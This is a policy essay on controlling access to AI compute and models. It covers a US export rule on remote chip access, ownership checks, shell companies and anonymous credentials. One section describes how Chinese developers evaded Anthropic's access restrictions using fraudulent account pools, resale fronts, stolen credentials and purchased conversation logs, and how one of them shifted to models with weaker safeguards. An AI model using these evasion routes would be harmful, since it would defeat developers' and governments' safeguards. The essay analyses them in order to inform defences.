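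This is far below the level that Egan and Heim had in mind. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a customer with 760 of them would spend about $13 million a year and would need nearly four years to spend the $50 million that GPT-4 cost. Heim and colleagues say the data centres behind advanced models hold tens of thousands of chips.

The two thresholds also differ in that Egan and Heim count the operations a customer has bought over time, while the rule counts the capacity the customer can use. A customer renting 700 H100s would never reach the rule's threshold, but its total under the 2023 scheme would keep growing.

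| | Egan and Heim's proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | US compute providers | Data centres abroad that use advanced chips covered by US export rules |
| Threshold | Total operations, about enough to train GPT-4 | Capacity of 12,000,000 TPP |
| Customers affected | Anyone above the threshold | Companies with headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country |
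| Result | Checks, records and reports; a licence for listed organisations | A licence |

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses what to show people on a shopping site. BIS argues that these don't pose the same threat to national security. But a provider can use the exemption only if it knows what its customer is running, and Egan and Heim warned that providers often can't verify this. A recommender also needs many of the same chips as a chatbot.

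A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips be diverted. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports.

### What a data centre has to find out

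BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly. They have to find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts.

Suppose a company registered in Singapore orders 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Norway. The order comes to 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold. The company's documents show that a holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns it, and the holding company turns out to belong to a firm headquartered in Shenzhen. The ultimate parent is therefore Chinese, and the Norwegian operator needs a licence.

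An order for 500 chips would come to only 7.9 million TPP. But suppose the customer also rents 400 chips at the operator's site in Sweden. If the two sites are "linked data centres", which share resources, balance work between them and copy data as one system, the total is 14.2 million and the operator again needs a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping computing for customers covered by the rule separate from everything else.

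BIS is less clear about whether to add together the computing supplied to different customers. It refers in one place to computing supplied to "an entity" and in another to "companies". An operator with two unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 400 H100s, would be unwise to assume it is below the threshold.

The operator has to trace the ownership of every large customer to find the few who need a licence, because it can't rely on who looks Chinese. The Singapore company didn't look Chinese. The operator also has to keep its ownership records up to date, since a Chinese firm could buy the Singapore company a year after the first check. The rule covers "indirect" access too, so the operator needs to know whether a customer is renting the chips on to somebody else.

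The test concerns companies, so it avoids the problem that made Anthropic switch off its models in June. Employing a Chinese engineer doesn't trigger the test for a Norwegian firm, and employing an American doesn't exempt the Shenzhen firm's subsidiary. A Singapore start-up owned directly by three Chinese citizens, however, may have no parent company. The operator's due diligence should reveal the owners' links to China, but if the start-up really runs its business from Singapore, it might not need a licence under the headquarters test alone.

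Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they could "face future export restrictions". This threat gives the US government influence over a Norwegian company that it doesn't otherwise regulate, because a data centre that can't buy the next generation of American chips will soon lose customers to competitors that have them.

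### Objections and early effects

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, so many of their formal objections are probably still to come. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the treatment of linked data centres to be among the main subjects of the comments. It also says that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access. If BIS now regards some of those deployments as violations, the operators could fairly reply that BIS itself had advised since 2009 that cloud computing was outside the rules.

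Ownership data may be hard to get legally. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) warned that European data protection law and China's law against foreign sanctions may forbid companies from obtaining the information BIS wants under the Affiliates Rule, a different export rule that also depends on who owns a company. A data centre in Norway could face the same legal conflict when it asks a customer who its Chinese shareholders are. Parker Poe also said that no screening product on the market could add up the stakes held by owners on different restricted lists.

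The policy may also have drawbacks that Egan and Heim predicted for a complete ban. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, and that Chinese developers may shift to training models at home. The figure covers only the first few weeks, and some delayed deals may go ahead with licences. Based on its data, SemiAnalysis also says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If so, checks on renters cover only part of the problem, because a company with smuggled chips doesn't need to rent.

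The government also made the rule in an unusual way. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that he had never seen that happen with a BIS rule. Companies will have to ask BIS to interpret a text that it didn't write.

### Data centres in the United States, and other countries

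Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) describes a bill in Congress by John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat. The bill would address chips that stay in the United States by creating know-your-customer (KYC) rules for US cloud companies, to find out whether certain foreign organisations are using American data centres to train AI models.

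The sponsors described it slightly differently. Moolenaar said it would "require" providers to verify their users. Gottheimer said it would give companies the legal clarity to report misuse, which sounds more like permission than an obligation. A provider that is allowed but not required to report has some reason not to, because it would lose a paying customer and its competitors might stay silent. US banks largely ignored even a reporting requirement until the government began to punish them.

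Heim and colleagues list China, the European Union and the United Kingdom, alongside the United States, as places that were trying by 2024 to introduce new reporting duties for AI companies or the firms that supply their computing. A government can require providers to report how much computing a customer used without requiring them to establish who owns the customer, or the reverse.

Heim and colleagues think a compute scheme will work only if many countries adopt it, because customers can otherwise move to a provider with looser checks. In the November rule, BIS tries to get the same result through pressure. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. That may work while American chips are the best available, but it also gives those countries a reason to look for other suppliers.

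### Companies are harder to count than people

UIDAI deals with more than a billion people, so nearly all its checks have to be automatic and very cheap. It paid its registrars 100 rupees for each successful enrolment. Compute providers have far fewer large customers and can spend much more on each. A $50,000 investigation of a customer renting 760 H100s would cost less than 0.4 per cent of that customer's $13 million annual bill.

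A person can review every case, which should reduce careless refusals. But providers still have an incentive to refuse, because they could lose their supply of chips by serving the wrong customer, while turning away a legitimate one loses them only a single contract. Some providers may therefore prefer not to serve a start-up with a complicated but innocent set of investors.

The harder problem is that a company has nothing as permanent as the fingerprints Aadhaar uses to stop people enrolling twice. A rejected customer can register a new company with a new name and new directors in a few days. Searching a register for duplicates wouldn't catch it, because the new company is legally a separate entity. The provider has to work out that the same people control both companies, which depends on ownership records that the customer may have written itself.

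## What a verified identity does not show: owners, resale and borrowed accounts

If the compute provider could run a perfect Aadhaar-style check on every director of a customer company, it would know that each director was a real person and would recognise any who came back with a new company. It still wouldn't know whether the directors ran the company or had only lent it their names.

Similarly, a developer checking individuals could use tokens to stop a banned user from opening a second account in his own name, barring fraud at enrolment. But he could come back through somebody else's account, and the token would show only that the other person had not registered before.

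### Who is behind a company

A shell company is a legal entity with no real business. Setting one up can cost as little as a few hundred dollars. Most have lawful uses, but criminals also hide behind them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, therefore requires countries to ensure that authorities can identify a company's real owner. In practice, this depends on whether the agents who form companies ask their customers for identification.

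Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012), in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether they do. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which documents the agent needed. They assigned versions of the email at random. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In others, he worked on government procurement in a country known for corruption, or advised Muslim charities from Saudi Arabia, which the researchers chose to suggest a risk of terrorist financing.

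Of the agents who replied, 48 per cent didn't ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID, and 22 per cent asked for no identification at all. On average, a buyer would have had to email only 11 or 12 agents to get an offer of an untraceable company. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than agents in rich countries. Only 10 of the 1,722 agents in the American sample asked for certified ID.

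The agents also paid little attention to obvious warning signs. Of the emails from the consultant from a corrupt country, 8.9 per cent received an offer with no ID check, almost the same as the baseline of 8.7 per cent. For the terrorism profile the figure was 5.4 per cent, partly because more agents ignored the emails. One agent still offered to form the company anonymously for an extra $25 and wrote that "we don't require any documents from you at all".

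The experiment measured offers made by email, and some agents might have asked for documents before completing an order. More than half never replied, but most of them were probably not refusing suspicious customers, because the vast majority also ignored a harmless inquiry from the researchers.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round from 2020–21, with about 5,400 emails. Governments had tightened the rules since the first round, but the share of emails that led to an offer without ID rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent. The two rounds covered different pools of agents, so the rise doesn't prove that compliance got worse, but there is no sign that it improved.

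Several governments had also created public registers of company owners, but owners didn't have to prove what they entered. The British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". An Aadhaar-style check would have caught that entry, but not a nominee, a real person who agrees to appear in the records on someone else's behalf. Company-formation agents sell nominee directors and shareholders as an ordinary service.

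Egan and Heim count on banks to have already asked compute customers about their owners. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested this in *Banking bad?* by forming shell companies and using them to ask banks around the world for accounts. The banks treated risky and innocuous companies almost the same, both in offering services and in identifying owners. A compute provider with a few dozen large customers can investigate more carefully than a bank answering emails, but it shouldn't assume that a company with a bank account has already been checked seriously.

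### Real people, borrowed accounts

Individuals can lend their names too. A mule account is a bank account that criminals use to move stolen money, sometimes with the help of the person who opened it. India has many despite Aadhaar. ANI's *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026) reports that the government's cybercrime centre had identified 2.74 million. The home ministry told Parliament that the authorities had also blocked more than 1.57 million SIM cards (Mehta, *Centre Blocks 3,718 Fraudulent Apps, Saves ₹11,158 Crore From Cyber Fraud*, 2026).

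These totals include accounts and SIM cards regardless of how the holders proved their identity, so they don't measure how often Aadhaar fails. The Week's *How gaps in banking system and policing are fuelling cyber fraud* (2026) describes police tracing money through fake identities as well as mule accounts, so some of the accounts counted may have involved forged papers that a fingerprint check would have exposed.

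But a mule account can also be opened with a correct identity check. A student might open an account with his own fingerprint, which UIDAI correctly confirms as his, and then let a stranger use the account for a fee. The bank knows who the student is but nothing about the stranger moving the money. The police can find the student, but he may know very little about the stranger.

Names on the accounts also haven't been enough to recover most of the money. *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021* (Ranjan, 2026) reports that India's reporting system had saved about 110 billion rupees since 2021, while scams had totalled more than 550 billion. The Week reports that police do much better when victims report a fraud almost immediately, before the money has passed through many accounts.

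The Reserve Bank of India's innovation arm has responded with software called MuleHunt, which monitors accounts after they are opened. *Reserve Bank to lock suspicious accounts* (George, 2026, in Malayalam) reports that the software looks for patterns such as money arriving from many sources and leaving quickly, and that it also uses internet addresses and device information. So even in a country where nearly every adult has a verified identity, banks need to monitor what people do with their accounts.

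Borrowed accounts could be an even bigger problem for AI developers than for banks, because someone who lends out an AI account may risk little more than losing it. Lending out a bank account risks a criminal charge and trouble with one's own money.

### The false accounts at Anthropic

The best public evidence on large-scale evasion of AI access rules concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic forbids rivals from distilling Claude without permission and doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

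In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may not have looked unusual on their own. One network, run by a service that resold access, controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests.

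Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives much larger numbers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. The campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi total about 190 million exchanges, though part of the increase since February may reflect better detection.

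These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and the company also campaigns for the export controls that it says the copying undermines. The three companies it named in February hadn't responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

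A strong identity check would have stopped some of this. Many of the accounts used invented identities, and with a check like Aadhaar's each would have needed a real person who didn't already have an account. But Anthropic describes other routes that such a check wouldn't close:

- Some requests used stolen credentials that belonged to legitimate customers, who would have passed any check.
- MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company that didn't disclose its connection to MiniMax.
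- SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so for those it didn't need an account at all.

Proof of nationality would not have helped much either, because Anthropic's restrictions also depend on who owns the customer. Most of the 5,380 accounts that Moonshot used to pass its own users' requests to Claude appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and a genuine Singaporean passport does not show who its holder works for.

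Intent is even harder to establish. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar. The request becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and checking one user's ID would not reveal that pattern.

### What further checks would need to know

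Other checks can address these gaps, but each requires more data about customers.

| What the identity check misses | Further check | Extra data | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls a company | Ownership registers and the seller's own investigation | Owners' identities, home addresses and nationalities; sources of funding | Nominees and false entries |
| Accounts that work together | Comparing payments, timing and usage | Payment records, internet addresses and request data across many accounts | Honest customers may look coordinated |
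| Resale | Approving resellers and auditing them | A name or code for each end user | Unapproved resellers keep no honest records |
| A borrowed or stolen account | Checking the person again when behaviour changes | Device history and repeated selfies or key checks | A willing lender can pass the check |
| Nationality | A passport or citizenship record | Citizenship, and for firms the nationalities of staff | It doesn't show whom the person works for |
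| Intent | Comparing the stated purpose with actual use | A description of the work and information about requests | A cover story may fit the usage |

When the customer is a company, Egan and Heim propose that compute providers ask about anyone to whom it sublets computing. They also suggest that government investigators carry out spot checks, which is realistic when only a few customers are large enough to matter, and that the government consider paying whistleblowers. An employee may know who really controls a company even if that person isn't listed in any register.

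Usage data seem to have done more than identity documents to expose the copying campaigns. Anthropic noticed accounts with shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, and it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers through data attached to their requests. This shows how much a developer can learn about its users without asking for a passport. The conversations that Chinese developers passed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data from people, many of whom didn't know that Anthropic was receiving this information.

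Pattern detection also makes mistakes. For example, students who share a university network might look coordinated. If a detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 100 million honest accounts, it would flag 100,000, about four times the number of fraudulent accounts in the February case. A developer could ask only flagged users for ID, which lets honest ones clear themselves and spares everyone else the check. Anthropic says its systems can ask for ID when they detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail the check.

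A developer that limits resale can still protect users' privacy by asking approved resellers to give each end user a code and keep the names to themselves. The developer can then ban one user without learning who he is. But strict checks may also push people towards unapproved resellers, where they could lose more privacy than they would in an ID check. In the forum thread that began with *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a user who didn't want to hand over a photograph listed paying somebody else for access to GPT-5 as one of his options. According to Anthropic, operators of unauthorised services often save their users' conversations without consent, and some sell them to AI developers.

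### Do the checks deter anyone?

Critics of identity checks argue that a determined state or large company will get past them, while ordinary users hand over their documents without any benefit. One forum user said he had faced a comparable check only twice before, for American tax records and for a large bank transfer, and thought both were justified because they protected his own money. Another had paid a year in advance for a service built on OpenAI's models and found he could use only the older ones.

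Defenders answer that checks still make large-scale abuse more expensive and leave a record that investigators can follow.

How much more expensive depends on how quickly the developer finds and bans false accounts. Suppose an abuser needs N accounts at a time for a campaign of T weeks, each account lasts L weeks before a ban, and each verified identity costs c. If nobody can verify twice, the abuser needs new people after every round of bans, and the total cost is roughly:

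N × c × (T ÷ L)

In a hypothetical 13-week campaign, an abuser keeps 3,500 accounts running and pays $100 per identity, a price invented for this example. If each account is banned after a week and nobody can verify twice, the abuser needs 45,500 people and pays about $4.6 million. If banned people can verify again, the same 3,500 people are enough, and the cost is closer to $350,000. The cost is also $350,000 if the developer takes the full 13 weeks to notice anything, even with a perfect one-per-person rule.

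A company that can spend $50 million training a model could pay any of these sums, so the critics are probably right about the largest abusers. But few criminal groups could pay $4.6 million, and even a large company might struggle to recruit 45,500 people without one of them revealing the scheme. The calculation also suggests that a one-account rule achieves little without good detection.

Alibaba's quick move to a second pool of accounts supports the critics. But Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities and turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. This shows that obstacles can change a determined company's behaviour, although here the obstacle was the model's safeguards, and the abuse moved elsewhere instead of stopping. Anthropic also saw no attempts to copy its Mythos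 models, which the general public can't use. This could mean that careful vetting works, or only that the public models were easier to reach.

The record left by an identity check is probably most useful against small offenders the police can reach. It is less useful against a foreign company that uses other people's names.

Developers could settle much of this argument by publishing a few figures. The most useful would be the share of accounts banned for serious abuse that had already passed an ID check. If it is high, abusers are getting through. The price of verified accounts on illegal markets would also help, since it should rise if checks make them harder to obtain. Developers would also need to measure the burden on honest users, including how many gave up when asked for ID and how many were wrongly refused.

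A trial would be better still. A developer could introduce checks for suspicious accounts in randomly chosen countries or products first, much as Jharkhand introduced fingerprint checks in some blocks before others. This would be better than randomising individual accounts, because a network with accounts in both groups could shift its work to the unchecked ones. Abuse would then fall in the checked group and rise in the other, and the check would look effective even if the total hadn't changed. The developer would also need to track stolen accounts and resale during the trial, and to get figures from its competitors. Otherwise it would count an abuser who had moved to another company as deterred.

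## Proving eligibility without revealing identity

To show an AI developer that she is a real adult, a user currently has to photograph a document that also contains her name, birthday and passport number. Cryptographers have been working since the 1980s on an alternative called an anonymous credential, a signed digital statement that lets its holder prove a fact about herself without revealing who she is. With one, a developer could learn from the check only that an account belongs to one eligible person.

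### Signatures and selective disclosure

A credential starts with a digital signature. The issuer, say a passport office, keeps a private key secret and publishes a public key. It uses the private key to calculate a signature, a long number that depends on every character of the document. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. If the holder changes her year of birth on the document, the signature no longer matches.

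With an ordinary digital signature, the holder of a document has to show all of it, because a service can't check the signature otherwise. Selective disclosure lets her show only part. The issuer attaches a random number to each detail, hashes each pair and signs the list of hashes. To prove her date of birth, she reveals the date and its random number. The service hashes them together, finds the result in the signed list and learns nothing from the other hashes. Without the random numbers, the service could discover a hidden date of birth by hashing every date in the past century, about 36,500 guesses.

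*Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026) points out that the signature itself still works as a unique identifier. If she shows the same signed list to an AI developer and a pharmacy, both receive the same long number and can use it to match their records, even if neither knows her name.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It lets the user prove that she has a valid signature without showing it.

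A standard example, the Schnorr proof, shows how this is possible. Suppose a user called Marta has a secret number x, and everyone knows y, the remainder after dividing 2ˣ by 23. If x is 6, then 2⁶ is 64 and y is 18. Anyone could find x by trial and error here, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do it. Marta proves that she knows x as follows:

1. She picks a random number r, say 5, and sends t, the remainder after dividing 2ʳ by 23. Here t is 9.
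2. The developer replies with a random challenge c, say 4.
3. Marta calculates r + cx, which is 29, and sends s, the remainder after dividing it by 11. (The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this example.) Here s is 7.
4. The developer checks that 2ˢ and t × yᶜ leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 13.

Someone who didn't know x could prepare a t that worked for one challenge, but would fail if the developer chose a different one. With only 11 possible answers, a cheat might succeed by luck, but with the much larger numbers used in practice, the chance is negligible.

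The developer learns nothing about Marta's secret, x, because it could have produced the same numbers without knowing x. It could pick 4 and 7 first and then calculate the t that makes the check work, which is 9.

Proofs about credentials apply the same idea to longer statements. Marta might prove that she holds a document signed by the passport office and that the date of birth on it is at least 18 years ago. The developer sees neither the date nor the signature, and a second proof looks unrelated to the first.

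Proofs that show eligibility without revealing identity are fast enough for everyday use. Bormann and Lehmann roughly estimate that the simplest method takes 10 milliseconds and one kilobyte of data. A method that works with the signatures issuers already use takes about 400 milliseconds and 300 kilobytes.

### A different tag for every service

So far the developer knows that an eligible person is present, but it can't tell whether it banned the same person yesterday. An Aadhaar token would reveal this, but UIDAI generates those tokens and can connect them all. Marta's phone can avoid the problem by calculating a tag itself, from a secret random number and the name of the service:

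tag = H(secret, service name)

H is a hash function, so the same inputs always give the same tag, but nobody can work out the secret from the tag. As with Aadhaar's tokens, a second account with the same developer produces the same tag, while other developers get different ones. The phone also proves in zero knowledge that it used the secret attached to her credential, which stops her from inventing a new secret for each account.

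*A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat, 2025) proposes tags of this kind for Europe's digital identity wallet. It defines privacy through a game. A service picks two users and may see as many of their tags for other services as it likes. A coin toss then decides which of the two registers with the service, and the service must guess which one it was. The scheme is private if the service can't guess correctly noticeably more than half the time, even with the issuer's help.

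The secret has to be long and random. If the phone used a nine-digit passport number instead, anyone with a list of tags could hash all billion possible numbers and identify every user. The phone also has to take the service name from its encrypted connection to the service. Otherwise a dishonest developer could request a user's tag for a rival's service and compare lists.

Adding a counter to the formula allows a fixed number of accounts per person:

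tag = H(secret, service name, index)

If the developer allows three accounts, the phone proves that the index is between 1 and 3 without revealing which. This would help the freelance programmer who works for two companies but can verify only one of them with OpenAI. But the three tags look unrelated, so a user banned from one account can still open the other two. Using the month as the index would prevent the developer from tracking anyone for longer than a month, but its bans would also last no longer than that.

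### One check from start to finish

Suppose the law forbids a developer from serving children and citizens of five particular countries, and the developer wants to give each person only one account. Marta, who is 28, could prove that she qualifies like this:

1. Her phone generates the secret and sends the issuer a commitment, which is a hash of the secret and another random number. The issuer can't find the secret from this, but Marta can't swap it for a different one later.
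2. The issuer checks her passport, and checks that she doesn't already have a credential. It then signs a credential containing her date of birth, her citizenship, the commitment and an expiry date, and ties it to a key in her phone's security chip.
3. When she opens an account, the developer sends its conditions and a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
4. Her phone calculates the tag. It then proves that the issuer signed her credential, that the credential is still valid, that she was born on or before 5 December 2008, that her citizenship isn't on the list of five, and that the tag comes from the committed secret.
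5. The developer checks the proof and searches for the tag among those it already has. It finds no match, so it opens the account and stores the tag.

| | Knows | Doesn't learn from the check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Marta's passport details, and that she has a credential | Her secret, her tags, and where she uses the credential |
| Marta | Her details, her secret and all her tags | What else the issuer and developer record about her |
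| Developer | That the account belongs to one eligible person, and that person's tag | Her name, birthday, citizenship, passport number, and tags elsewhere |

A thief who stole the developer's list would get random-looking codes instead of passport photographs. The developer could also have used this method to comply with part of the US government's June 2026 order, by asking individual users to prove American citizenship without recording anyone's nationality. But the users would have needed credentials before the order arrived. A proof based on one passport also can't show that Marta has no second citizenship, so it is better for showing that someone belongs to a permitted group than for excluding members of a barred one.

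### Credentials built on government documents

The Anon Aadhaar software project adds zero-knowledge proofs to a document that about 1.34 billion living people already have. Its *How Does It Work?* explains that the software uses the QR code on Aadhaar letters, which carries UIDAI's signature. The software checks this signature inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the Aadhaar number stays hidden and the holder can choose which other details to reveal. PSE's *Announcing Anon Aadhaar* reports that making a proof in a web browser takes about 30 seconds on average. That is slow compared with the methods for Europe's wallet, but bearable for a one-time check.

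The project didn't need UIDAI's cooperation, which made it easier to launch but limits what it can prove. UIDAI didn't tie the QR code to a phone, so someone with a copy of another person's code could make the same proof. The code also contains no secret that only the holder knows, so UIDAI could recalculate any tag based on the code's contents alone and identify the holder.

Cryptography also can't correct a misunderstanding of what a document shows. *DIP-40*, a proposal for the Devcon technology conference in Bangkok, would have let people upload their Aadhaar QR code, generate a proof in their browser and receive a ticket discount for Indian citizens. It treats the proof as evidence of nationality, but foreign residents can also have Aadhaar numbers, so someone who isn't Indian could get the discount with a valid proof.

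The European Union has a far more ambitious plan. A 2024 law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official documents. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) mentions identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records. The virologist who wants restricted help with her research might be able to use her education records to prove that she has the right degree without giving her name. The developer would still have to find out whether her laboratory had approved the project.

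The rollout of the EU digital wallet is behind schedule for its deadline of 24 December 2026. In mid-September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted only three of 27 countries that had delivered. *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reports that Romania launched its wallet around then. On 2 December, Daily Baltic reported that a Latvian official expected practically no country to meet the deadline, partly because the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. He may not have been counting wallets that launched before those requirements were final.

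The first version also won't be fully anonymous. By law, the wallet must not let issuers or anyone else track what people do with it. To stop services from matching signatures, issuers will give each wallet a batch of credentials and the wallet will use each one once. This is cumbersome because issuers would have to sign 26 billion credentials a year if 100 million people made five checks a week. Single-use credentials also don't protect people from the issuer, which knows whom it gave each credential to and could identify the user if a service shared its records. Lehmann concludes in another set of slides that the design fails to meet the law's requirement.

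According to Bormann and Lehmann, the EU's wallet doesn't use zero-knowledge proofs yet because Europe's cybersecurity agency has to approve the cryptography and the security chips in phones support only one older kind of signature. A design by Germany's interior ministry (BMI) left out zero-knowledge proofs altogether. Standards bodies are now working on two methods that the EU is considering for a second version of the wallet.

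The wallet law also gives users the right to use a pseudonym with any service that accepts the wallet, unless EU or national law requires the service to identify them. A developer that accepted the wallet for an ordinary chatbot would therefore probably have to let people register without their names. But epicenter.works' *eIDAS* (2026), an analysis by a digital-rights group, warns that draft rules from early 2026 would reduce this right to a pseudonymous login. It also objects that countries don't have to issue the certificates that let a wallet warn users when a service asks for more data than it registered for. A company that wanted too much information could base itself in a country that doesn't issue them. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports warnings from other groups that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make people easier to track.

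A pseudonymous login wouldn't enforce one account per person either, because a user can create as many logins as she likes. To enforce that limit, the wallet would need tags like those Mayrhofer and colleagues propose.

### World ID and personhood credentials

World ID works without government documents. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind it. The company scans people's irises with a device called an Orb, checks that they haven't enrolled before and puts an identifier on their phone. To recognise someone who tries to enrol again, the system has to keep data derived from everyone's irises, even if it deletes the images.

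In this respect World ID is more like Aadhaar's deduplication than a passport check, and it will face the same problem as it grows. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site citing Business Insider, reports that Orbs had verified almost 18 million people by April 2026, less than 2 per cent of the company's target of a billion. If false matches were independent, as in the formula for Aadhaar, reaching that target would multiply the number of false matches per applicant by about 55 unless the matching improved.

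World's large partners include the dating app Tinder, which gives verified users a badge, and *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) also lists Zoom and Docusign. In October 2026, World began offering its checks to banks and for AI agents that act on a person's behalf, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that the app is widely available, but that people still have to visit an Orb to prove they are unique. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of users could offer World ID as an option but couldn't rely on it alone.

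Users also have to trust the company for a long time, because they can't replace their irises. Several countries have investigated it or temporarily banned its scans over privacy concerns. *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (TechSpot, June 2026) reported job cuts at the company, and InternetUA reported that the company's heads of security and privacy had left in the preceding months. This is a reason to prefer designs in which users don't have to depend on one company, though it doesn't show that anyone has misused the data.

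*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a general type of credential that different institutions could issue. Its authors mainly wanted a way to distinguish real people from AI systems online. They say they don't endorse World ID or any other particular system. Three of them worked at OpenAI, and another, Nadhamuni, had been UIDAI's head of technology.

An issuer must give each person at most one personhood credential, and the credential must prevent anyone from tracing its holder's activity or linking it between services, even if the issuer and the services work together. In one possible design, each new holder adds one public key to a list the issuer maintains. The holder later proves in zero knowledge that she has the private key for some entry on the list, without revealing which one, and supplies a tag for the service.

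To check that an applicant doesn't already have a credential, the issuer can use existing documents, biometrics or a "web of trust", in which credential holders vouch for newcomers. Vouching is good evidence that an applicant exists but weak evidence that they don't already have a credential, because circles of friends who don't know each other could each vouch for the same person.

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, so that no single body could decide who takes part online. Having several issuers weakens bans, however, because one person could hold a credential from each. In the earlier example of a 13-week campaign, an abuser needed 45,500 people to keep replacing banned accounts. If the developer accepted credentials from five issuers and each person could get all five, the abuser would need only 9,100 people.

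| System | Who checks that people are unique | What it stores | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anon Aadhaar | UIDAI, when people enrol | UIDAI has its usual records; the user has the signed QR code | Small projects, such as the proposed conference discount |
| EU wallet | Each country, through its own identity system | Governments have their usual records; the phone has the credentials | Three of 27 countries had delivered by September 2026 |
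| World ID | Tools for Humanity, by comparing irises | Data for comparing irises; the phone has the identifier | Almost 18 million people by April 2026 |
| Personhood credentials | Any issuer that services trust | As little as the issuer needs to prevent duplicates | A proposal; British Columbia issues something similar |

### Someone still has to count people

Zero-knowledge proofs can hide a register of people from a developer, but somebody still has to maintain it. The tag reveals a second account only if each person has one secret. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that someone who obtained several secrets could open several times as many accounts, and they call preventing this one of the main practical difficulties. An issuer that relied on passports might give two credentials to a person with two nationalities. A biometric issuer would catch most such people, but it would need a large collection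 of biometrics.

An AI developer could easily tolerate a duplicate rate like Aadhaar's, which would give only a few users a second credential. Fraud by the issuer's own staff is more dangerous. If a corrupt official issued credentials to 1,000 people who didn't exist, the developer would see 1,000 valid proofs with unrelated tags, but no names or photographs that might look suspicious, so someone independent would have to audit the issuer.

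Anonymous credentials also exclude anyone shut out of the identity systems they are built on. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. A developer that accepted only credentials stored on a phone would also exclude people who share a phone or don't own one.

### Lent credentials and lost phones

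Marta can still approve a request for somebody else, even though the security chip in her phone can stop her from copying her credential. Adler and colleagues expect that "authentication farms" could appear, where people pass the check for money and hand the account to a bot. Limiting each person to one account per service makes these farms less profitable.

Anonymity makes lending safer for the lender, though. When a student in India lends out a bank account, the police can find the student. An AI developer that stores only a tag can ban the lender, but it can't tell the police who they are. After a ban, the lender can still sell access to every other developer's models, because those developers can't recognise the tag.

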